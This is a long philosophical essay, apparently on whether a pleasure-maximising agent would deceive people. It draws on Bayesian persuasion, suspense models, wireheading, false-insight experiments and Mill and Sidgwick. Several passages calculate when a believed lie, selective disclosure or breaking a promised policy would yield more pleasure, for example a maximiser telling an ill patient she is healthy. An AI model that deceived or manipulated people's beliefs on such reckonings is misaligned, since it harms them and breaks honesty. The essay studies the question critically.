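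Most information also has some use. Lipnowski and Mathevet give the example of a job candidate who could find out five minutes before a talk whether the slides contain embarrassing typos. The candidate may prefer not to know if there is no laptop to fix them with, because knowing would only be a distraction, but would rather know if there is one. A maximiser has to count both how unpleasant information is and how useful it is, so it will often tell people unpleasant things that they can act on.

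### Temptation and partial truths

For many people the graph is neither concave nor convex throughout, and the best policy may be to reveal part of the truth. Kamenica explains how to find the best policy with a diagram that plots the listener's pleasure as a curve against her belief. If a policy leaves her with one of two beliefs, her average pleasure is the height, at her prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the curve. The most she can get from any policy is therefore the height, at her prior, of the concave envelope, which is the lowest concave curve that nowhere dips below the original. If the envelope touches the original curve at her prior, the adviser can do no better than silence.

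Lipnowski and Mathevet apply the method to a man deciding whether to invest his money or spend it on a holiday in Hawaii, where the chance of rain is 40 per cent. His prudent side wants to invest whatever the weather, and let us say that investing is worth 0.5 to him. But if the weather might be good, resisting the holiday is unpleasant. In their model, resisting takes 1 − 2*r* off that value when the chance of rain, *r*, is below one half, and nothing when it is higher.

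If his adviser says nothing, he invests and gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the adviser tells him the forecast, he invests when the forecast is rain and gets 0.5. When the forecast is sun, resisting Hawaii would lower his payoff by more than investing would raise it, so he goes, which counts as 0 on this scale. The chance of rain is 0.4, so his average is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the full truth is worse for him than silence.

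Partial truth is better than either. When the weather is going to be perfect, the adviser tells him to go on holiday one time in three and to invest the other two. When it is going to rain, the adviser always tells him to invest. He hears "go" 20 per cent of the time and gets 0. He hears "invest" the other 80 per cent, and since half of those cases are rainy, he no longer feels tempted and gets the full 0.5. His average is 0.4.

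The graph shows why this is the best the adviser can do. The man's pleasure is 0 until the chance of rain reaches 25 per cent, climbs to 0.5 at even odds and stays there. A straight line from the left-hand corner to the point at even odds passes above the curve, and its height is 0.4 at a 40 per cent chance of rain. Finding an envelope can be very hard when there are many possible states. Lipnowski and Mathevet show that in cases like this one the adviser needs to consider only a few beliefs, which for the Hawaii trip are certain sun, even odds and certain rain.

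In the published version of their paper, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) sum up the lesson as that someone who suffers from temptation "should not know what he is missing". The man told to invest doesn't know whether it is sunny in Hawaii, and he is happier for not knowing. This applies only to information that feeds the temptation. If he were instead uncertain about the return on the investment, which doesn't tempt him, the adviser should tell him everything.

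Another of their cases is a politician who has campaigned on a firm opinion and suffers in proportion to how far new evidence moves her from it. Lipnowski and Mathevet find that she should seek either all the available information or none. Partial information has no advantage for her, because her discomfort grows linearly while better information keeps improving her decisions. The politician chooses which experts to consult, so people can impose an honest disclosure policy on themselves without a separate adviser.

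### Advice without reasons

A doctor can advise a patient to diet without telling her what the blood test showed. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that if a person dislikes information for its own sake but can still make use of it, one of the best policies is to recommend an action. The recommendation leaves out every detail that makes no difference to what she should do, and she is no worse off without those details because she didn't want them. She also has good reason to follow the advice, since the adviser chose the policy for her benefit.

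The result depends on that shared interest and may fail if the adviser wants something else. It also fails for people who like knowing things. If only one action is possible, the adviser will recommend it whatever the facts are, and a curious person will learn nothing. A recommendation may also hide little, because when each diagnosis calls for a different treatment, anyone who hears the recommended treatment can work out the diagnosis.

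Lipnowski and Mathevet's most uncomfortable example is a patient who likes good news but would rather not hear that she is ill if her illness is untreatable. The doctor's best policy is to recommend no treatment only to healthy patients, and to recommend aggressive action (never smoking again, say) to all ill patients and sometimes to healthy ones. This differs from the policy one would expect, which is to say nothing when illness is likely.

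With the values from their diagram and a 50 per cent chance of illness, the doctor would give the aggressive advice to about 18 per cent of healthy patients. A patient who hears it concludes that she has about an 85 per cent chance of being ill. On their scale, where 0 is the best possible result, this policy averages −0.074, compared with −0.080 for the full truth and −0.125 for silence.

A doctor who gave a healthy woman advice meant for the sick would normally count as deceiving her. In the model this is not deception, because she knows how often healthy patients are given the same advice and allows for it. Real patients rarely know this. If she took the advice at face value, she would be certain she was ill, and the doctor would have misled her for a gain of at most 0.006 per patient over telling the full truth.

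### Suspense and surprise

So far the adviser has had one chance to speak. But a detective novel takes several hours to reveal a single fact, and readers enjoy the delay. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) explains why mathematically. A moment is suspenseful if the reader's beliefs are about to change a lot, and surprising if they have just done so. More exactly, suspense depends on the variance of the beliefs she might hold after the next chapter, and surprise on the distance between her present belief and her previous one. For example, opening an admissions letter from a university is suspenseful, and getting a second letter that withdraws the offer is surprising.

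Suppose the butler is either guilty or innocent, and the reader thinks at first that the probability of guilt is 0.5. By the time she learns the truth, her belief will have moved by 0.5, up or down, so its total variance is 0.5² = 0.25. An informed reader's beliefs can't drift in a predictable direction, so the variances of the separate steps must on average add up to 0.25, however the author spaces out the clues.

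Suppose the pleasure of each step is the standard deviation of the reader's next belief, which is the square root of its variance. If the author reveals everything at once, the reader gets √0.25 = 0.5. If the author divides that variance equally over four chapters, each chapter has a variance of 0.0625 and gives the reader 0.25, for a total of 1.0. The reader gets twice the suspense without the author saying anything false.

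These figures count only the probability that the butler is guilty. Ely and colleagues add up the variance over both guilt and innocence, which doubles the budget to 0.5 and raises the totals to 0.71 and 1.41, but leaves their ratio at two to one. A more serious worry is that, in this model, relabelling a four-chapter story as eight chapters can create more suspense. Ely and colleagues call this an unappealing feature and suggest dividing by the square root of the number of periods when the choice of period is arbitrary. With that correction, a well-paced four-chapter story scores 0.5, the same as a one-chapter story.

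But even with the correction, there is still a case for pacing within a book of fixed length. If the author of a four-chapter novel reveals everything in one chapter, the corrected score is 0.25, half what the same novel would score with even pacing. A maximiser needs this comparison because it usually has to decide how to use an evening rather than how many parts to divide it into.

Ely and colleagues also work out how the most suspenseful novel would unfold. After the first of four chapters, the reader should think it either 75 or 25 per cent likely that the butler did it. If the clues keep pointing the same way, her confidence in the more likely verdict should rise to 85 per cent, then 93, then certainty. Each later chapter should also carry a chance of a twist that reverses the verdict, about 15 per cent at first, then 9, then 7. Later twists are more dramatic, and one in the last chapter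 shows that the verdict she held with 93 per cent confidence was wrong.

Surprise is harder to supply. With three chapters, the best plan begins by moving the reader's belief from 50 per cent to 75 or 25 per cent. The second chapter then either settles the question or returns her to 50 per cent, in which case the third settles it. Her belief moves by a total of 1.0 if the second chapter returns her to 50 per cent, but by only 0.5 if it settles the question. An author who published only the more surprising books would lose the surprise once readers knew that the second chapter always undid the first, because they would no longer believe the first. Ely and colleagues similarly argue that a sports channel can't surprise viewers by showing only matches with great comebacks. It must also show some matches in which one team takes an early lead and keeps it.

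The model also implies that spoilers are as bad as possible, because revealing everything at once produces the least suspense and surprise. Christenfeld and Leavitt claimed in a 2011 study that readers prefer spoiled stories. Ely and colleagues are sceptical, because the effect appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler separately, not when they worked it into the text, so readers may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

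A more important restriction is that people have to be in a mood to enjoy uncertainty. Ely and colleagues remark that someone awaiting the result of an operation won't be. Giving a patient a diagnosis in stages is unlikely to make it more pleasant. The model supports withholding and delaying information in novels and football, where the audience has come for the suspense, but not when the information is bad news.

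### Evidence from audiences and players

In *Unscripted Drama*, Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020) tested whether suspense and surprise hold people's attention. They modelled television audiences for English Premier League football minute by minute, using close to 50,000 observations. Suspense and surprise both helped to explain how many people were watching, as did what the researchers call shock, the difference between the chances of each result before kick-off and the chances at that moment.

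Results differ in other studies on whether suspense or surprise matters more. According to the review in *Beliefs That Entertain* (Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues, 2024), suspense had a much larger effect than surprise in the study of 540 football matches, but in 80 men's tennis matches the effect of surprise was two to five times as large as that of suspense. In 104 professional games of the shooting game Counter-Strike, streamed on Twitch, suspense attracted viewers and surprise had little effect. An analysis of 477 basketball games found positive effects of both.

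Gandhi and colleagues had far more data, 2.8 million matches of the online game League of Legends, in which two teams of five fight for about half an hour. They estimated each team's chance of winning at every minute and looked at whether players then played another match. Players were more likely to play again after a suspenseful match, especially if they had lost, but less likely to after a surprising one. If players simply enjoyed surprise, surprising matches should have made them more likely to continue.

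They then asked how the game could reveal its winner in a way that kept people playing. A computer search through possible versions found one that revealed more in the first five minutes and less later. Winners are more likely than losers to play again, and the new version was predicted to raise the average player's likelihood of playing again by 43 per cent of that difference. A second method of estimation put the increase at about 103 per cent, roughly the same as the effect of winning rather than losing. However, nobody has played the new version, and both estimates come from a model fitted to the existing game and differ by more than a factor of two.

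All these studies measure watching or playing, but a hedonist needs to know about pleasure. People may keep watching because they are anxious, or play again because they are annoyed that they lost. Gandhi and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about audience figures. If a referee ignored a shocking foul, viewers might well stay to see what happened next, but a sport in which referees ignored fouls would probably be boring.

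Götz, Stieger and colleagues came closer to measuring pleasure by having 251 German spectators report their feelings through an app during the 2018 World Cup. The spectators' feelings changed strongly with how Germany was playing. Much of a fan's pleasure or misery therefore depends on who is winning, which no disclosure policy can alter. Ely and colleagues allow for this by adding a separate amount of pleasure for the desired result. This addition doesn't change the best way to reveal the result, but suspense may be a small part of what the fan feels.

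### How much an honest maximiser gives up

An honest disclosure policy rules out lies but still leaves the adviser in control. The man who is thinking about Hawaii learns only what his adviser has decided he should learn. Even if he is glad of this, the adviser is still steering him, though more openly than Yudkowsky's puppet master.

This reply also depends on the adviser sticking to the policy. Lipnowski and Mathevet suggest two situations in which this is a reasonable assumption. A regulator can set the rules before anyone knows the facts, and a law that gives patients access to their results can stop a doctor from hiding them. Kamenica adds that an adviser who deals with a long series of people may keep to a policy to protect its reputation. None of these reasons applies to a maximiser that is alone with one patient and has just seen a bad scan. It promised to say nothing, but telling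 her "you're healthy" would now please her more, if she believed it. A maximiser would also have to decide whether to let her know its policy at all.

Her ability to reason matters just as much. She has to remember, while frightened, to work out that a reassurance given to 80 patients out of 100 justifies a confidence of only 0.625. A listener who knows the policy but forgets to correct for it is as easy to please with a lie as one who was never told about it. A maximiser therefore gives up more pleasure by being honest with people who reason less carefully.

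In the health example, the best known policy gives 0.71 and a believed lie gives 1. A believed lie also beats the best known policy for any other patient who enjoys being more hopeful and isn't yet certain of being healthy. Under a known policy her pleasure is an average over several beliefs, some of which must fall short of certainty, while a liar can make her certain every time. How much the lie adds depends on her prior. If it is 0.95, silence already gives her √0.95, about 0.97, and a lie adds less than 0.03. If it is 0.1, silence gives her 0.32 and a lie adds 0.68. These figures leave out any harm the lie does her later, which may be great. But they suggest that a maximiser would lose little pleasure by being honest with people who already expect good news, and much more by being honest with those who have most to fear.

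A credulous audience would get more from dishonest entertainment too. Suppose the author of the four-chapter mystery promises at the start of every chapter that it will reveal the murderer, and breaks the promise three times. A reader who believed it each time would get 0.5 from every chapter, or 2.0 in total, twice the maximum an honest author could give her. But she would have to forget the earlier broken promises. Most readers would stop believing the promise by the third chapter, and some would stop reading.

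## The reply that pleasure can be produced without changing beliefs

An honest adviser gives up some pleasure because the adviser can only use words to produce it. Someone who could act directly on the woman's brain would not need to tell her anything, true or false, about the chess problem. If pleasure is a feeling, puzzles and beliefs are only indirect ways of causing it, and a maximiser would drop them once it had a more efficient method. Such a method would contradict premise 4 of the argument for deception, which is that no source of pleasure that works without beliefs yields as much for the same resources.

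Being able to produce pleasure by direct stimulation would not by itself make the maximiser honest, because it could still add pleasure with any lie that takes almost no effort, such as praise for an ugly dress. It would stop lying altogether only if direct stimulation already gave people as much pleasure as they can feel, because lies could then add no more.

### Constant bliss and a raised baseline

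The crudest way to produce pleasure without changing beliefs is to stimulate the brain's reward circuits all the time, often called wireheading. David Pearce has campaigned since the 1990s for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026), he complains that discussion always returns to the rat in James Olds's laboratory, which stimulated its own brain 7,000 times an hour until it died of self-neglect. He would instead raise the set-point, the level around which a person's mood goes up and down, and leave her thinking and motivation as they are. He expects that a lasting change would have to be genetic, and cites twin studies in which genes account for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in long-term well-being.

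The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has warned people to run from any pill that would make them permanently happy. He compares emotion to a compass, which is worthless if it is stuck on north. BLTC Research's *Life in the Far North*, an essay from the organisation that publishes Pearce's work, replies that people are guided by the difference between one feeling and another, however good or bad they feel overall. Someone with chronic depression may be miserable every day, but some days are less terrible, and that difference is enough to guide them. Hyperthymic people, whose normal mood is unusually high, are happy every day and happier when doing what they like best. David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) makes a similar suggestion. An animal could feel thirst or weariness as a drop in pleasure instead of as pain, and it would still look for water or rest.

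Hyperthymic people show that a high set-point is compatible with an ordinary working life. It is less clear whether a high set-point leaves beliefs accurate. BLTC Research says that people of average temperament think the hyperthymic are too optimistic, while the hyperthymic think everyone else is too gloomy. It claims only that a mind running on gradients of bliss could keep its critical insight "in principle". If some of the high mood comes from expecting things to go better than they will, raising everyone's mood would also increase the number of false beliefs, even if nobody lied.

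### Wanting and liking

The rat's pressing shows how much it wanted the stimulation, but not that a single electrode gave it more pleasure than food. Constant stimulation may therefore be a harder way to produce pleasure than the experiment suggests. Neuroscientists, notably Kent Berridge, separate wanting from liking. They measure wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward, and liking by its facial expression when the reward arrives. Rats lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at water saltier than the sea. Their reactions change in the same way as human reports of pleasure. For example, after a period without salt, both rats and people enjoy the same salty water.

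The LessWrong essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* collects experiments that distinguish wanting something from liking it. Mice with raised levels of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, work harder for sweet food and are more difficult to distract, but show no sign of liking the food more. When a drug raises dopamine in people, the increase correlates with how much they say they want more of the drug, but hardly at all with how much they say they like it. Losing dopamine doesn't seem to reduce liking either. Chocolate milk tastes just as good to patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, and people on dopamine-blocking drugs still find cocaine pleasant, even though they want it less.

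Pearce concludes that the rat was not blissful and was, in a sense, "urgently miserable". The experiments show only that an animal can press a lever frantically without getting much pleasure from it, so they leave open how this rat felt. A hedonic maximiser that judged its success by how eagerly people came back for more could therefore cause widespread craving and record it as pleasure.

Pearce would target the systems that seem to produce liking, such as the brain's own opioids. The human evidence closest to what he wants comes from deep brain stimulation for severe depression, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the subgenual cingulate cortex. He cites sustained remission in a small group of patients in 2008, and says that such patients regain interest in work and other people and do not crave the current. A hedonist counts relief from misery in full, so the electrodes did these patients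 a great deal of good without giving them any false beliefs. But this is an advocate's summary of a small study, and raising someone to a normal mood may be much easier than keeping her far above it. Pearce lists several ways the brain counteracts persistent stimulation, such as reducing its number of receptors, and BLTC Research grants that no licensed antidepressant reliably brings permanent bliss.

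So premise 4 may well be true now, at least for healthy people. A maximiser working today could not use an electric current to replace all the pleasure of a happy marriage. The reply is better understood as a prediction that a future maximiser will be able to do so.

### Whether the joy of solving needs a belief

Suppose an electrode could produce a feeling just like pleasure. On a felt-quality theory, that feeling is pleasure, so the person's beliefs need not change. The reply is harder to defend on an attitude theory such as Feldman's, because some pleasures depend on beliefs. A woman can be pleased that she has solved a chess problem only if she believes she has solved it, so no electrode can give her that pleasure while she knows she is stuck.

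It could give her other pleasures, though. She might be pleased simply to be having a lovely sensation, which is how Feldman explains sensory pleasure in general, and she would be right that she was having it. A stranger possibility is to change what pleases her. BLTC Research describes a 1998 discovery at the University of California medical school that electrical stimulation of a tiny area on the left side of the brain makes a person laugh and find everything irresistibly funny. She need not be mistaken about what is in front of her to find it hilarious. A similar electrode might make the chess player delighted that she is stuck. Her pleasure would then be an attitude towards something true, and a maximiser would value it as highly as the pleasure of solving the problem. (If being delighted involves judging that there is something good about being stuck, the electrode has changed that judgement.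 It has still not misled her about chess.)

An attitude theory therefore doesn't rescue premise 4. It implies that some pleasures, including the joy of having solved something, come only with the corresponding belief. Experiments on false insight fit this fairly well. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, gave 150 students lists of ten related words to memorise, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then four anagrams. The letters of one anagram spelled "endanger", but the researchers had arranged them to look like "gardener", which the word list had put in the students' minds. After each anagram, the students said whether they had had an "aha" moment and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 10.

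On 37 per cent of the trap trials, students gave a wrong answer and had an aha moment about it, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for the other kinds of anagram. Students who had both true and false insights rated the strength of the false ones at 5.81 on average and the true ones at 6.12. A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the effects of two factors, a list that suggested the wrong word and letters that resembled it. False insights occurred on 24 per cent of trap trials with both factors, 12 per cent with only the list, 7 per cent with only the resemblance, and 9 per cent with neither.

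The students thought they had solved the anagram, but they hadn't. The experiment shows that planting a false belief can easily produce the joy of solving, and it gives no example of that joy without the belief. If anything, it supports the argument for deception, because giving people a list of gardening words is easier than operating on their brains. Being right still has a small advantage. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, asked people to work out how magic tricks were done and found that correct solutions brought more pleasure and certainty than wrong ones.

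### Feelings that change beliefs

A maximiser might try to produce the pleasant feeling of discovery without giving people a wrong answer. But the feeling tends to spread to whatever the person is thinking about. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, showed people hard-to-prove claims, each with its last word scrambled, such as "Free will is a powerful *oinliusl*". Participants had 15 seconds to unscramble the word ("illusion"). They then saw the whole claim, rated how true it was from 1 to 12, and reported whether the anagram had given them an aha moment.

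In the first of two samples of 1,500 people, the average rating was 7.21 with an aha moment and 6.35 without one, and in the second it was 7.34 and 6.52. People might have reported more aha moments for claims they already found convincing, since they rated each claim before reporting whether they'd had one. But the researchers also randomly assigned some participants to see the claims without anagrams, and their ratings were lower by 0.87 in one sample and 0.59 in the other. Many more people dropped out of the anagram groups, so the researchers ran another experiment with hints to even out the difficulty. Claims averaged 6.94 when people saw them while solving the anagram, and 5.98 when ten seconds passed between the anagram and the claim. The average was 5.97 in a group who rated each claim before solving an anagram from a different claim.

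An effect of about one point that disappears within ten seconds is hardly brainwashing, but constant stimulation would leave no ten-second gap for it to fade. Every thought would coincide with the feeling and, if the effect lasted, would seem slightly truer than it should. Laukkonen and colleagues mention the philosopher Rob Sips, who described an "accelerating stream" of aha moments that wrecked his view of the world as he became psychotic. One man's memories can't establish that the feelings caused the illness, but they suggest what too much insight might be like.

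If deception must be intentional, a maximiser that aimed only at the pleasant feeling would not be deceiving people whose beliefs shifted as a side effect. But it would still be changing their beliefs, which this reply was supposed to avoid. It would be safer to choose pleasures that don't feel like knowledge, such as the warmth of a bath, which is unlikely to change anyone's mind about free will.

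Drugs have produced the feeling of discovery in a purer form. *Scientific Items*, a medical note from 1888, reports that people coming round from ether often had an intense perception of the secret of existence but could never retain it once fully awake. The physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote his down, and in an 1870 lecture quoted by Erowid (2002) he gave it as "A strong smell of turpentine prevails throughout". William James tried nitrous oxide to help him understand Hegel, and the notes of his that The Paris Review reproduces include "By George, nothing but othing!"

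These men seem to have felt the pleasure of a great discovery while discovering almost nothing. They presumably believed at the time that they had found something, so the pleasure still involved a belief. Yet James knew that he had inhaled a gas, and he thought well of the experience afterwards, which suggests that some of the pleasure survives knowing its cause. The false belief can also outlast the drug's effects. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* argues that insights under psychedelic drugs can change people's worldviews significantly, for better or worse.

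### Knowledge lost rather than falsified

A more serious objection to constant bliss is that the person might stop forming beliefs altogether. Suppose a device keeps the woman at 100 units whatever she does. Finding out whether her husband is faithful can't make her any happier, either through the news itself or through what she does about it. The expected gain in pleasure from learning anything is 100 − 100 = 0. She may still feel curious if the device leaves her curiosity alone, but satisfying it won't add to her pleasure.

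Even if she kept trying to learn, she would have lost some of her ways of telling whether she was right. *The Aha! Glow*, a paper from 2026, reviews evidence that solutions accompanied by a feeling of insight are more likely to be correct, in anagrams, magic tricks and several other kinds of puzzle. Suppose half of the woman's chess solutions are right, and she gets the feeling with 60 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A solution that comes with the feeling is then right with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. If a device gives her the feeling every time, that drops to 50 per cent, and she can no longer use the feeling to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This can happen without her believing anything false. If she knows about the device, she can discount the feeling, but she still loses the information it used to give her.

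Using an electrode to produce pleasure might also disrupt learning. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* cites recordings in which single neurons in the ventral pallidum, a part of the reward system, carried signals for liking, wanting and learning at different moments. Nobody has shown that stimulating these neurons to produce liking would disrupt learning, and a more selective method might avoid the problem.

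In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates imagines the extreme case, a life of pleasure without any knowledge, which he calls the life of an oyster. Someone living it couldn't remember past pleasures, look forward to future ones or even notice the present ones. As an argument against hedonism, Heathwood points out, this has a weakness: lives with memory and anticipation typically contain much more pleasure, so a hedonist can also prefer them. That answer works for actual oysters but fails if a machine can give the oyster as much pleasure as the philosopher. A maximiser with limited resources would then have no reason to use any of them on memory.

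Making someone into an oyster with a permanent device seems to control what she knows, even if only as a by-product, because whoever switches it on settles that she will know nothing for the rest of her life. An anaesthetist also leaves patients ignorant of the operation without managing their beliefs, and their ignorance isn't what relieves the pain, just as the woman's isn't what gives her pleasure, but the anaesthetist wakes them up. Making her into an oyster isn't deception on the definition used here, because she ends up with no false belief, although Chisholm and Feehan would call making her lose true ones a negative form of deception. If she didn't understand beforehand that she would permanently lose her knowledge, it is also manipulation. A hedonist can consistently reply that the lost knowledge was never worth anything in itself, but this concedes that the control took place.

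### What a raised baseline leaves open

Pearce's version avoids this charge because it keeps the differences between feelings. In the earlier example, the wife got 10 units from believing her husband faithful, 2 from having no idea, and −20 from believing that he was having an affair. If the treatment adds 50 to each, she gets 60, 52 and 30. Bad news still lowers her mood as much as before, so she has the same reasons to ask questions and act on the answers. Nobody has chosen her beliefs for her, and she can know all about the treatment without losing the benefit.

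Raising her baseline makes the truth easier to bear, but the maximiser still has the same reasons to lie to her. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the gaps between them, so believing him faithful is still worth 30 units more than knowing about the affair and 8 more than ignorance. A treatment that shrank her mood swings to a tenth would reduce the gain from lying and the misery of finding out by the same proportion. Only considerations outside her mood, such as the maximiser's time, would matter more than before.

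A strict maximiser might not stop at a raised baseline. Suppose that constant bliss is worth 100 units a day and that a life with ups and downs averages 90. If constant bliss makes the woman neglect herself and die after ten days, as the rat did, it yields 1,000 units, while a life of 20,000 days with ups and downs yields 1.8 million. But if someone else feeds her and keeps her safe, constant bliss over the same 20,000 days yields 2 million, and is the better choice as long as caring for her reduces pleasure elsewhere by less than 200,000 units. BLTC Research allows that, in theory, machines could one day take over everything unpleasant or merely mediocre, so that people would need no dips in mood, but it calls this conjecture. A strict maximiser would use such machines if they added more pleasure than was lost elsewhere by running them.

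## The reply that false beliefs cost more pleasure than they bring

Raising people's mood does not change a maximiser's reasons for lying, so a hedonist who wants to defend honesty has to show that premise 5 is false. That premise says that a false belief adds more pleasure than it later takes away. Hedonists have long denied this, at least as a general rule.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill admits that a lie would often get someone past a momentary embarrassment, but he thinks people who reason this way overlook most of the harm. Lying weakens the liar's own regard for truth. Every departure from truth, even an unintended one, also weakens "the trustworthiness of human assertion", which Mill regards as the main support of social well-being. He still allows exceptions, chiefly for withholding information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when this can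 only be done by denying the truth.

Henry Sidgwick argues much the same in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thinks the general usefulness of telling the truth is too obvious to need proof, but he notices that most people would lie to an invalid to spare her a dangerous shock, and that nobody minds telling stories to children. If a kind lie is ever right, he sees no way to decide when except by weighing what the particular lie gains against the "imperilment of mutual confidence" it brings. So Mill and Sidgwick both thought premise 5 was sometimes true, but much less often than a person tempted to lie would suppose.

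### What a lie costs

False beliefs most obviously reduce pleasure by leading people to make bad decisions. A wife who wrongly believes her husband is faithful may have another child with him, and a patient who wrongly believes she is well may put off making a will. The person who told the lie can rarely foresee which later decisions will depend on it.

The wife might also find out. In the earlier example, she got 10 units of pleasure from believing her husband faithful and 2 from having no idea whether he was. Suppose these are monthly figures, so the lie gives her 8 units a month more than silence would, and that finding out would take away 500 in total. (She would learn about the lie as well as the affair, and many happy memories would be spoiled.) The lie then increases her expected pleasure if the chance of exposure each month is below 8/500, or 1.6 per cent. At 1 per cent, the expected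 loss is 5 units a month, less than the 8 she gains.

But the husband also has to explain where he was on Thursday and why his phone was off. If he tells five lies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being discovered in a given month, at least one will be discovered in about 4.9 per cent of months. One discovery is enough to expose the affair, so the expected loss rises to about 25 units a month, three times the benefit of the deception. Fred, the secret believer, avoided this risk only because he told nobody and died at the same moment as his wife.

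The damage to trust falls largely on other people. A patient who hears that doctors reassure people whether or not they are healthy will take less comfort from good news, even when it is true and comes from a doctor who has never lied. *Lay perspectives of the open-label placebo rationale*, a study of people in a placebo experiment, mentions the further risk that deceived patients will disengage from healthcare. Compliments please us because we think the speaker might have said something else, so they also lose their value if we learn that people give them regardless of what they think.

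Finally, people are poor judges of when a lie will help. Suppose someone has 100 chances to tell a kind lie. In 10 of them the lie would add 5 units of pleasure overall, and in the other 90 it would take 5 away. If she judges each case correctly 80 per cent of the time, she will tell 8 of the 10 good lies and 18 of the 90 bad ones, for a total of 40 − 90 = −50. A blanket rule of honesty would give a total of 0, so she does better to follow it, although she knows that it forbids some lies that would have done good.

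### Why a little optimism can pay

None of this shows that the most pleasant belief is exactly true. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, give a reason to think it usually isn't. People enjoy looking forward to things, so someone who overestimates her prospects is happier now. But she also acts on the overestimate, which makes her decisions worse. Brunnermeier and Parker work out which beliefs would give her the most happiness on average over her life, counting anticipation and memory as well as what she experiences at the time. They calculate that average with the true probabilities, so expecting a good outcome doesn't make it count as more likely.

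When beliefs are close to the truth, the benefit of a little optimism is larger than the loss. Each extra bit of optimism adds about the same amount of anticipation, but a small error in a decision does very little harm. For example, investing slightly more than the best amount is nearly as good as investing the best amount. The gain therefore grows in proportion to the bias, while the loss grows with its square.

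Suppose a woman who is opening a restaurant overestimates her chance of success by *b*. Suppose also that the extra anticipation adds *b* units of pleasure and the resulting mistakes remove 2.5*b*² units (these numbers are invented). Her net gain is *b* − 2.5*b*², which is largest when 1 − 5*b* = 0, or *b* = 0.2.

| Overestimate, *b* | Gain from anticipation | Cost of mistakes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
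| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |

She does best if she overestimates her chance of success by 20 percentage points, which leaves her 0.1 better off than if she believed the truth. If she overestimates it by 40 points, her mistakes cancel out everything she gained.

The best overestimate is smaller when mistakes do more harm. If the harm is ten times as great, or 25*b*², the best overestimate is 0.02 and she gains only 0.01. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people adjust in roughly this way, and point to experiments in which people give more accurate probabilities when they have more to lose by being wrong.

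The hill also has to be rounded, so that a slight overestimate does very little harm. Suppose instead that any overestimate would lead her to sign a lease she can't afford, which reduces her pleasure by a further 0.15. The best she can then get from optimism is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so she should see her chances as they are.

The case for optimism also weakens when other people rely on the same belief. If 100 lenders trust her forecast and each loses 2.5*b*², as she does, but only she enjoys the hope, the total is *b* − 252.5*b*² and the best overestimate falls to about 0.002. If the lenders enjoy the hope as much as she does, the best overestimate goes back up to 0.2, but only if each person's mistakes hurt that person alone, which isn't the case in a town where everyone trusts the same flood forecast.

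The best bias can also be large. Brunnermeier and Parker show that people may gain from buying something like a lottery ticket, on which they should expect to lose money, because owning it lets them dream about winning. The best belief can differ from person to person. In one of their examples, an asset has a 75 per cent chance of doing well, but 78 per cent of investors put the chance at 82 per cent and the other 22 per cent put it at 38 per cent. The two groups bet against each other, and both beliefs bring the same average happiness.

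All these biases come from inside the person, through a process that Brunnermeier and Parker think is hard-wired and unconscious. Nobody has lied to her, so she has no lie to discover and no reason to trust people less. A friend who lied to give her the same optimism would risk being caught and making her less trusting, and would also have to know her true chances well enough to stop at 0.2.

### Positive illusions and depressive realism

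The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in a 1988 review, *Illusion and Well-Being*, that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and expect too much of the future. They thought these illusions help to keep people happy and productive. If they are right, that is evidence that false beliefs can benefit people. But illusion and happiness would also be correlated if happiness made people optimistic, and people who don't already have an illusion might not benefit if a friend tried to give them one.

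In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson ran an experiment that seemed to show that unhappy people see things as they are. They had students press a button and estimate how much control it gave them over a light. According to The Medical Republic's *Sorry, depression doesn’t mean you’re more realistic*, the depressed students judged their control better, while the others overestimated it. Psychologists call this depressive realism. It suggests that a maximiser could cheer up depressed people by making their beliefs less accurate.

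Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the idea again in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, with 248 people recruited online and 134 students. According to Disabled World, they added a measure of bias and varied how much control people really had. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports that people with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control in the online sample, while symptoms didn't predict bias in either direction among the students. Neither sample gave any sign that depression makes people more realistic, although it is debatable whether the study was close enough to the original to count as a direct replication.

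These experiments show no gain from false belief or from ignorance. People in the online sample who had an inflated sense of control were, if anything, less happy. The results remove some of the best-known support for thinking that accuracy makes people sad, but they don't refute Taylor and Brown, since illusions about a light bulb may have little to do with illusions about one's marriage.

### People who decline to be tested

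Huntington's disease is a harder case for this reply, because the truth can be terrible and there is no cure. A person with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the faulty gene. Symptoms usually begin between 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show, almost always correctly, whether a person will develop the disease.

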